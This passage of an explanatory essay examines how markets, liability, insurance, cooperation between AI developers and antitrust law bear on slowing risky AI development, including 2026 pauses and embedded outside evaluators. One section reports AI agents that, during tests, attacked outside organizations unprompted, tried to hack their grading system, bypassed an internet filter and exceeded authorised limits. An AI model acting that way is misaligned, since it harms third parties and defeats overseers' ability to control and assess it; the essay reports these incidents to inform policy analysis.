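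Liability can work even when customers can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one. If courts make the developer compensate all 20 businesses, the fault costs it $200 million a year, twice as much as the precaution. This works only if the victims can show what caused their losses and the developer has enough money to pay.

Insurance makes a developer pay for the risk of accidents through regular premiums. An insurer that expects $200 million in claims will charge at least that much, and it can offer a lower premium to a developer that fixes a fault. Because the insurer would have to pay the claims, it also has a reason to inspect the product, as insurers did with steam boilers. Inspection is especially useful when a developer is too optimistic about its own work. But if an insurer charges careful and careless developers the same premium, insurance weakens the incentive to be careful, because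 a careless developer no longer pays for its accidents.

These safeguards depend on information. Askell and colleagues point out that passengers can't judge the safety of aviation software, and that AI models are at least as hard for customers to assess. A developer may not understand its own product either. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare transport with social media. Harm from a vehicle failure is fairly easy to trace to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. The harms of social media are much harder to trace, and researchers still disagree about them. They conclude that market forces were arguably too weak to make social media companies serve the public. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

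Even transport is a less reassuring precedent than it may seem. Narayanan and Kapoor note that society has had over a century to develop transport standards, and that in the early decades of the car people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

### Several developers or one

Competition can also protect the public by preventing everyone from depending on the same system. If all hospitals use one AI model with a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, there is a 1% chance each year that every hospital will be in trouble at once. If the hospitals divide equally among five such models with unrelated faults, the chance that at least one model fails rises to about 4.9%, but the chance that all five fail in the same year is one in ten billion. A health service can cope with losing a fifth of its systems much more easily than with losing all of them.

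However, if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the same arithmetic favours having fewer developers. If five developers each have a 1% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of them will is 4.9%. The five AI systems may also share flaws, as systems can in Choi and colleagues' model, and hospitals that use five brands would then have less protection than they thought.

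The choice between one developer and several therefore depends on which danger is more serious. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about AI systems escaping control than about people using AI for their own ends, through terrorism, cyberwarfare, attacks on democracy or the exploitation of others. They call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They accept that central control might help against a misaligned system, but it would concentrate power, which they fear too.

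The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that restricting the release of powerful models is a fragile defence, because other developers can match the most advanced capabilities within months. It favours helping society withstand attacks, for example by paying people who find software flaws, testing the defences of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

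This is an argument against central control more than for leaving safety to the market. Screening DNA orders is a public good, so a market will supply too little of it. Kapoor and Narayanan want legislation, public funding and cooperation among agencies, and they support rules on transparency and auditing. They also regard voluntary tests before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took a stronger pro-market position in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wanted AI companies to be free to build as fast as they could, as long as government did not protect them from competition, but he also wanted governments to work with companies on defences against misuse.

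### What ownership does

Owning a model, and the chips that run it, gives a developer a reason to invest in it. Demsetz made the same argument about patents and copyright. Few people will bother to develop new ideas if anyone can use them for free, so private rights make ideas appear "at a more rapid pace". He considered this speed an advantage, but with AI the pace is what worries people. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open models as one way to reduce the rewards of being first. The drawback is that a developer can withdraw a faulty model running on its own computers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

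Ownership can also make people patient. Demsetz pointed out that a landowner who exhausts the soil lowers the price the next buyer will pay, and so has a reason to consider people not yet born. An AI model gives its owner less reason to be patient, because a newer model may overtake it within weeks. The developer's brand and future earnings last longer, and shareholders have a reason to protect them. That motivates shareholders to prevent only harm that would lower the company's value.

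Trade secrecy protects a developer's lead, but it also hides the flaws the developer has found. In Choi and colleagues' model, each firm keeps its test results private, so a firm can learn about a shared flaw from its rival only after the rival's product has gone on sale. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's safety claims. But Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race suggests that publishing everyone's capabilities could make the race more dangerous. A law could avoid much of this problem by requiring developers to disclose safety tests but not the methods behind their models' abilities. Patent law already requires inventors to publish their inventions in return for a property right.

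Secure property also limits what a government can do. Coase observed that a government can seize what a firm would have to buy, and that it faces no competitor that would keep it efficient. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property for public use. This makes it harder for a president to take over a powerful model, although it could also help a developer resist a safety rule that most voters support. The protection is incomplete because governments can pressure companies without taking their property. One example of state control that worries Kapoor and Narayanan is the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

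The most important property right for this purpose, a right not to be exposed to an AI catastrophe, does not exist, so a developer does not have to buy anyone's permission to take the risk. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and could remove the risk by spending $50 billion. The expected harm is $100 billion, or $12.50 for each of the world's 8 billion people, while the precaution would cost them only $6.25 each. They would all be better off if they paid the developer to remove the risk. But collecting the money would be extremely expensive, and each person would benefit from the precaution whether or not they had paid.

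Paying one developer to slow down might not achieve much. Demsetz imagined a farmer who offers to pay an engineer to stop building a dam on common land. The engineer can promise to stop, but can't promise that another engineer won't continue the work. Similarly, anyone with enough chips and expertise can try to build frontier AI, so a developer that accepts money to slow down can't guarantee that its competitors will too. Giving every person the right to forbid the risk would create the opposite problem, since any one of 8 billion people could refuse permission or demand an enormous price for it. People who are not yet born can't bargain at all.

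### A harm larger than the company

If courts make developers pay for the harm they cause, the public does not have to organise a payment in advance. But a company can't pay more than it has. Most large companies also have limited liability, so their shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. Demsetz explained this rule as a way to protect shareholders from the decisions of managers they don't control. The rule also leaves victims unpaid for any damage that exceeds the company's assets.

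Suppose the developer in the last example is worth $1 trillion. If the disaster happens, it owes $10 trillion but can lose only $1 trillion. With a 1% chance of disaster, its expected loss is $10 billion, so it won't spend $50 billion to prevent an expected harm of $100 billion. The precaution would leave society $50 billion better off on average, but the developer $40 billion worse off.

Liability still does some good here. The developer would pay $4 billion to halve the risk, because that would save it an expected $5 billion. It would also take every worthwhile precaution against accidents that cost less than the company is worth. Liability falls short only for expensive precautions against very large disasters.

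Competition among smaller developers makes customers less dependent on a single supplier, but it makes this weakness worse because each developer has less to lose. If ten companies worth $100 billion each replaced the $1 trillion developer, and each could cause the same disaster with the same probability, each company's expected loss would be only $1 billion.

Managers of a real company would have other reasons to be careful because, as Askell and colleagues stress, people in AI companies care about more than profit. Fear of the catastrophe itself would restrain them less if, as in Tan's model, they expected a rival to go ahead anyway.

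Deciding how much a developer should owe is also hard. Choi and colleagues calculate the liability that would give a single firm the right incentives about when to release a product. If *D* is the harm to society and *C* is the benefit to users per dollar of the firm's profit, the best liability is *D*/(1 + *C*). When users gain $4 for every $1 of profit, the firm receives a fifth of the total benefit and should bear a fifth of the harm. Full liability would make it hold back products that are good for society. For a harm of $10 trillion, the right amount would be $2 trillion, which is still twice what the developer in the example could pay.

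That formula applies only to the release decision. A developer deciding whether to buy a precaution that doesn't affect the product's benefits should be liable for all of the harm, so no single level of liability is right for both decisions. Choi and colleagues also find that two firms can still rush to release their products when liability is at the best level, because liability does not remove the reward for being first.

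Overconfidence is another difficulty. A developer that believes the chance of disaster is 0.1%, when it is really 1%, will reject the $50 billion precaution even if it has unlimited money and must pay for all the harm it causes, because it expects to lose only $10 billion. Choi and colleagues cite a related finding by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles that a tax on expected harm falls short because regulators can't observe what developers believe about the risk.

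### Ways to repair the market

Defenders of the market approach have proposed several ways to give developers more to lose. A government could refuse to let a developer operate without liability insurance. The developer would then pay for the risk every year, and a competent insurer would reduce the premium if it took the precaution. The effect depends on how much cover the law requires. If the developer is worth $1 trillion and faces a 1% chance of the $10 trillion disaster, the results are as follows:

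| Insurance required | Total that developer and insurer can pay | Expected cost to the developer | Does the developer buy the $50 billion precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 trillion | $10 billion | No |
| $1 trillion | $2 trillion | $20 billion | No |
| $5 trillion | $6 trillion | $60 billion | Yes |
| $9 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 billion | Yes |

The precaution becomes worthwhile once developer and insurer together can pay more than $5 trillion. That is many times the capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurance companies. An insurer that sold more cover than it could pay for would, like the developer, leave part of the risk to other people. A government could promise to pay the rest, but then it would have to calculate the premium itself or leave taxpayers to bear the risk for nothing. Insurers would also have no history of AI catastrophes to base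 premiums on, and insurance cannot compensate anyone for a catastrophe that nobody survives.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed another solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would let courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would charge the developer for the larger risk it took before any catastrophe happened, since afterward it might be unable to pay and its victims might be dead.

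Suppose that, besides the 1% chance of disaster, the developer has a separate 10% chance of causing a near miss, and the $50 billion precaution would prevent both. The developer already expects to lose $10 billion from the disaster, so the precaution is worthwhile if the expected award for a near miss is more than $40 billion. At a 10% chance, that requires an award of more than $400 billion. But the developer can't pay more than $1 trillion for a near miss either, so if the chance of a near miss is below 4%, even an award that takes the entire company is not enough. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that cause several near misses before a disaster.

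It also needs considerable help from the state. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation for the actual harm. If a near miss did $100 million of damage, that ratio would allow about $900 million, far less than the $400 billion in the example. A penalty that large would require a change in the law or a fine set by the legislature. The government would also have to make developers report near misses, because larger penalties give them more reason to hide them.

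Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes a market for regulation. The government would set a limit on acceptable risk and license private regulators to keep developers within it. Each developer would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking AI systems. This answers part of Hayek's objection to central planning, since the government would not need to know how to inspect every model. Private regulators could also pay for experts and computing power that a public agency might struggle to afford.

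But developers would prefer a lenient regulator, so the government would have to withdraw the licences of regulators that allowed too much risk. It could compare their records on common accidents, but when disasters are rare, a bad regulator may look as good as a careful one for many years. If a regulator's only client has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is about a 90% chance that the regulator will still have a perfect record after a decade. The government would have to judge the quality of the regulator's inspections instead, which would require many of the experts it had hoped to leave to the market.

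## The case that rival developers can restrain themselves

A government would have to impose each of these repairs to the market. Developers could restrain themselves sooner. Askell and colleagues count a company as cooperating when it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, on the understanding that others will too. A company can do this and still compete to build better models than its rivals.

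Of the five conditions that they think favour cooperation, one is trust and the other four concern the payoffs, but all five reinforce one another. A company that learns its rival also fears a race has more reason to trust it, and a company that shows trust usually receives it in return. Distrust spreads in the same way. Repeated dealings help because a company can respond to a broken promise the next time they deal with each other.

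Cooperation is harder when the leading companies are nearly level, because each gains more by cheating, and when progress is very rapid, because a single broken promise may decide the race before anyone can respond. Askell and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Keeping that promise could end a race at its most dangerous point, but OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough and careful enough.

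### Sharing the prize

Companies have less reason to race if the winner shares its gains. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The share would rise with a company's profits relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

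In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, with $24 billion from the second band and $464 billion from the third. But signing costs little while nobody knows which company will win. A company in 2019 with a 1% chance of ever earning such profits would value the cost of its promise at only about $650 million.

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause mainly to spread the benefits of AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race and found that it could also make the race safer. Suppose five teams know nobody's capability, *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1. Without the clause, their race has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. Now suppose the winner must donate half of its prize, and each team values the donated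 money half as much as its own profit. If the winner's AI works, winning is worth 0.75 instead of 1, and losing is worth 0.25 instead of 0, because the losers value the donation too. With less to gain from winning, the teams raise their safety level from 0.4 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.08 to 0.21, so they would all be better off signing.

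The improvement depends on the losers caring about the donations. If they didn't, winning would be worth 0.5 and losing nothing, so the teams would take the same risks as before.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company gives up its profits alone. Collecting the money might be harder, since a company with such enormous profits could disrupt the legal proceedings against it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but they argue that the clause is easier to start, because it needs the consent of companies rather than a political majority, and that it could distribute money across borders.

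The closest real precedent is discouraging. OpenAI's for-profit arm once capped the profits it could distribute. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*, the OpenAI Foundation now resembles the foundations that control companies such as IKEA and Carlsberg. It may receive money from a competitive business and spend it on charitable goals, beginning with a $25 billion commitment that includes health programmes and disease research. The spending could do a lot of good, but rivals would have little reason to rely on a company's promise to share profits if the company could reorganise before the profits arrived.

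### When profit-seeking firms slow down

Fear of a shared disaster might restrain firms even if the winner kept everything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. A safety threshold marks the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. It rises steadily, but more slowly than the capability of a firm developing at full speed. Both firms are safe while neither exceeds the threshold. If either does, both face a hazard, the yearly rate at which a disaster could strike and permanently end their profits.

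In this model, racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means keeping level with the threshold as it rises. If a firm has passed the threshold, stopping doesn't make it safe immediately, because its existing AI remains dangerous until safety research catches up.

Suppose a year of racing adds one unit of capability, while the threshold rises by half a unit a year. Each unit of capability adds about 10% to a firm's own profit and takes about 6% from its rival's. Both firms start at the threshold and discount future profits at 8% a year. They face the same hazard, *h*, however far above the threshold they go.

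If both firms pace, each one's profit grows by half the difference between 10% and 6%, or 2% a year. At a discount rate of 8%, each firm is then worth 1/(0.08 − 0.02), or 16.7 times its current annual profit. If both race, profit grows by 4% a year, but the hazard adds to the discount rate, so each firm is worth 1/(0.04 + *h*) times its annual profit. That is 20 times annual profit at a hazard of 1% a year, so both firms prefer racing, but only 14.3 times at a hazard of 3%. Once the hazard exceeds 2% a year, both firms are worth more if they both pace.

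That comparison shows what the firms would choose together, but not what each would do on its own. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem deals with this second question, for firms whose choices depend only on current capabilities and the threshold. With the same numbers, it gives three ranges:

| Hazard above the threshold | What can be stable |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
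| From 2% to 5% a year | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 5% a year | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that paces for a year gives up half a unit of capability, which lowers its later profits by about 5%. If its rival keeps racing, pacing is worthwhile only when it avoids a hazard above 5%. If the rival paces too, the firm recovers about 3% because its rival is also less capable, so its net loss is only 2%.

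Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like an assurance game. Pacing can last because a firm that pulls ahead can expect its rival to try to catch up.

In the model, faster safety research would also make restraint easier. If the threshold rose by 0.8 units a year, the cutoffs would fall to 0.8% and 2%, because the firms would give up less growth by waiting for safety to keep up.

Below the lower cutoff, the firms race even though the danger to the public may be severe. They would race at a hazard of 1.9% a year, for example, which amounts to a 17% chance of disaster over ten years. The cutoffs also rise with the profits at stake. If capability affected profits five times as strongly, the firms would prefer joint pacing only once the hazard passed 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about harm to other people would slow down sooner. But the firms in their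 model know exactly where the safety threshold is, whereas real developers disagree about what is safe.

### Why secrecy matters

Real developers can use a new model internally before outsiders know what it can do, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which a firm's capability becomes visible only after a delay. A firm can then race secretly and build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, if the hazard is 2.1%, pacing is only slightly better than racing, and a delay of seven months is enough to make it fail. At 3%, pacing can survive a delay of up to about six years, and above 5% it can survive any delay. An outside reviewer who tracks a developer's internal progress could shorten the delay and make pacing possible in more cases.

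This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because each team in the 2013 model chooses its safety level only once, so it can cut precautions to beat a close rival without fearing a response. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep changing speed, so a firm can race if it sees its rival racing, and the prospect of this response discourages both from starting.

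Openness is therefore more likely to help while rivals have time to react. If AI started improving itself so quickly that a few months' lead was decisive, the 2013 model might fit better, and revealing how close the competitors were could make them less careful.

### The accidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Amodei wrote that nobody had asked the agents to attack their targets, and that they had also tried to hack the system grading their performance. The economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet. Anthropic's models also accidentally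 breached three organizations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Both companies then paused some of their work. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for models it was preparing to release. By its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It published that post on 31 August and released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day.

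OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. This time it said it would stop all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

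Other companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, while OpenAI was dealing with its latest accident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, though it restricted access at first. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. The Chinese company Xiaomi also released new open-weight models in September.

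The pauses probably delayed OpenAI only slightly. At the rate Epoch AI measured, 14 points a year, a developer that made no progress for two weeks would fall about half a point behind. The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models in September was two points, and OpenAI had stopped only some of its work. OpenAI missed an October launch by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but by mid-November a newer OpenAI model had overtaken Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis' index.

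OpenAI may have given up more by postponing its public listing. Berkowitz reports that Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 because the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. Even so, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 29 September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. That valuation was only what OpenAI was asking for, but nothing about it suggests that the company expected investors to punish it for the pauses.

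### Amodei's plan and the race to the top

Amodei proposed three steps in his essay of 12 September. First, each frontier developer would permanently host embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with access like that of employees. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to hosting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

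The other chief executives supported him in different ways. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and was the only one to make a specific commitment, that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote only that "Dario is right". Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

Amodei hopes that one company's good example will start what he calls a race to the top. In his November essay, he writes that when researchers choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. In the two-firm example, this would raise the payoff for being careful alone, because the careful firm would attract better staff.

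This kind of pressure works best for practices that outsiders can see and that don't make a company fall behind its rivals. Amodei admits that the strategy has a built-in tension, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field. thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race toward more powerful AI as well as better safety practices, which he argues is a bad trade if the best practices are still far from adequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters.

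### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to carry out its commitment. Six METR employees had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that they must also keep their work separate from METR colleagues, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

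METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can make METR remove only information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar* (2026) reports that METR may then tell the public whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, described only informal trials with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, with no formal arrangements for access.

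METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish its findings. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them, and CNA also reports that both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations with METR.

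Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison shows how limited the arrangement is. Large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, he says, whereas six people will struggle just to keep up with a frontier developer's internal documents. Bank examiners also report to a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, while METR can publish its findings but has no such power over Anthropic.

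Publication could still deter a company from breaking its commitments. But to support the mutual pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, evaluators would have to tell rivals quickly when a developer sped up. Anthropic treats details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, though they are some of the best evidence of how fast a company is moving. The current arrangement seems better suited to checking whether Anthropic follows its own safety rules than to assuring OpenAI or Google that it is not secretly speeding up. A narrower report, confirming only that a developer had stayed within an agreed limit, might reassure rivals without revealing how its models work.

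### Restraint, alarm or publicity

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At the rate Epoch AI measured, six weeks of general progress is about 1.6 points, most of the gap between the two leading companies in September. Anthropic probably lost less ground than that, because it delayed only one model.

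Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. The limit is small, but it applies directly to recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build more capable AI), which Amodei considers one of the two main reasons to slow down.

The six-week delay is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer can restrain itself under competition. The earlier pauses were mostly reactions to accidents, but OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work without waiting for a rival to do the same. That counts against the bleakest view of the race, in which a company always does better by going faster. But a company has selfish reasons to stop agents that attack strangers, such as avoiding lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. John Strand, who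 owns a security company, told Global Security Mag that models going rogue are a business risk. Self-interest could also explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, since few customers would want a model that exceeds its instructions. It gives a company much less reason to act on a danger that comes without warning or would mainly harm other people.

Even the six-week delay was a fairly easy test of restraint. Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on Artificial Analysis' index in November, so it had more room to wait than a company trying to catch up. The public also has only the company's word for the delay and its reasons.

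Some critics see the calls for restraint as advertising. The blogger Alberto, who thinks Amodei is mostly honest, notes that reactions to the September essay ranged from dismissing it as marketing before a share sale to complaining that pacing was nowhere near enough. He also observes that the timing was excellent for Anthropic, because the public was already worried, the recent attacks had made the danger believable, and Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that he doubted others could catch up. A common limit on the pace of development would help companies in that position keep their lead. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks later.

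A delay would be just as real if the motives for it were commercial, and Amodei was asking for safety regulation long before his company led the field. OpenAI also postponed its own listing, which fits poorly with the idea that all this was a sales campaign. The bigger problem with publicity as a motive is that it rewards companies for announcing restraint, whether or not they keep it up when it becomes expensive. Amodei accepts that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", in a passage that thezvi quotes with approval.

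Each company also decided for itself when to start and end its pauses. None of the pauses was part of an agreement with a rival, so they can't show whether developers would keep to a shared limit when breaking it would give one of them an advantage. Amodei's plan calls for such limits, but he warns that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

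## Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

The main legal obstacle to a shared limit is US antitrust law, which is meant to keep companies competing. Suppose five developers agree to delay their next models by six months, which costs their customers $10 billion and spares everyone else an expected $100 billion of harm. A legislator weighing everyone's interests would welcome the agreement, but a judge in an antitrust case would focus on the $10 billion, because the legal question is whether the agreement harms competition and the customers who benefit from it. The judge might not count the $100 billion at all, because it is an externality.

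This narrow focus is justified because developers that agreed to hold back better models could keep charging for the old ones while spending less on research, and call the delay a safety measure. Customers would face the same delay whether the developers acted out of caution or for profit.

### Illegal in itself, or judged by its effects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. They usually follow the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se" and won't consider any justification for them. These include agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

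A joint pause looks like a limit on output, because rivals promise to supply less of something customers want. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that if a court saw it that way, the developers would lose without any discussion of whether the pause had made people safer. Courts are more lenient when a product could not exist without cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the size of the field. That exception would be hard for AI developers to use, because each already sells its models without the others' help.

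Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be an acceptable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers could not argue that it was bad in their industry. The argument for pacing AI development is very similar.

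Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers must advise it before any court decides. A company that loses an antitrust case owes three times the damage it caused, so if ten million subscribers each lost $20, it would owe $600 million rather than $200 million. Customers and state attorneys general can sue over an agreement even if federal officials choose not to.

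### Which agreements carry the most risk

The legal risk rises as an agreement takes more decisions away from the individual developer. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, goes through many of the possibilities, and that analysis suggests roughly this ranking:

| Agreement | What each developer still decides alone | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing data on accidents | Its products, prices and release dates | Low |
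| Testing one another's models | What to do about the results | Low, but higher for unreleased models |
| Common safety standards | Whether to adopt them and when to release | Low to moderate |
| A shared threshold for release | How to meet the threshold | High |
| A joint pause | Very little about timing | Highest |

OpenAI and Anthropic tried joint testing in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Testing unreleased models could catch dangers earlier, but it might also reveal when a rival planned to launch. Rivals that know one another's plans can coordinate without a formal agreement.

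The wording of an agreement matters too. Holland & Knight, a law firm, contrasts a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the second promise much more favorably, but a company could keep it without slowing down at all.

Felstead also compares four versions of a plan that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the plan, when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models until the danger was under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A contract among the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would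 still stop its rivals' work. If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Features such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make a pause credible, but they are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. This is less of a problem in an assurance game, where separate public commitments might be enough and are fairly safe legally. In a prisoner's dilemma, rivals would need a penalty for racing, and writing one into a contract carries the greatest legal risk.

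AI companies that share an auditor may face legal risk even if none of them promises to pause. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July ruling in which a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit alleging that Atlantic City casino hotels gave private data to the same pricing software, knowing that their competitors did too. A different appeals court, which covers California, had rejected a similar claim in 2025. An evaluator working inside several AI companies would be wise to keep each company's secrets from the others, which makes it harder to warn one company that another is speeding up.

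### What the research law covers

Congress already protects some cooperation between rivals. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed as a research law in 1984 and renamed in 1993, requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. Members that notify the government are liable only for actual damages rather than triple damages. The law covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research results, so developers could probably use it to design safety tests together.

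The law does not cover agreements that restrict how members market or supply their products, which would include a joint delay in releasing models. It also generally excludes agreements that limit the research members do outside the venture, which would include a joint delay in training models. The law protects an organisation that writes common standards, but not the companies taking part.

Felstead suggests amending the law to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. Congress would then have to decide who reviews them, since developers could otherwise call almost any delay a response to danger.

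### The carmakers and the smog devices

Rivals can also use an agreement on timing to avoid making their products safer. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969), the Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to hold back equipment that reduced smog. In public, the companies were cooperating to solve the problem by doing joint research and sharing their pollution-control patents without royalties. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to install the equipment before a date they had all accepted.

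Events in California made the accusation plausible. In early 1964, the carmakers told the state they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. That June, state regulators approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers soon announced their own systems would be ready in time.

The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so the case never went to trial. They promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls and agreed to license their existing patents on those controls to anyone for free.

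AI developers are proposing to slow down capabilities, whereas the carmakers allegedly slowed down safety equipment. But an agreement between AI developers could also slow down safety work. If they agree on a list of safety tests, they may also come to an understanding that nobody will embarrass the others by doing more. Even the carmakers' royalty-free patents had a drawback, since a company gained less from an invention it had to share with its rivals. An agreement that sets a minimum and leaves every developer free to exceed it is less likely to hold back safety work. The carmakers' case also suggests that outsiders should help set the minimum, because a public regulator and a few independent inventors exposed how much faster the industry could move.

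### The lawsuits of 2026

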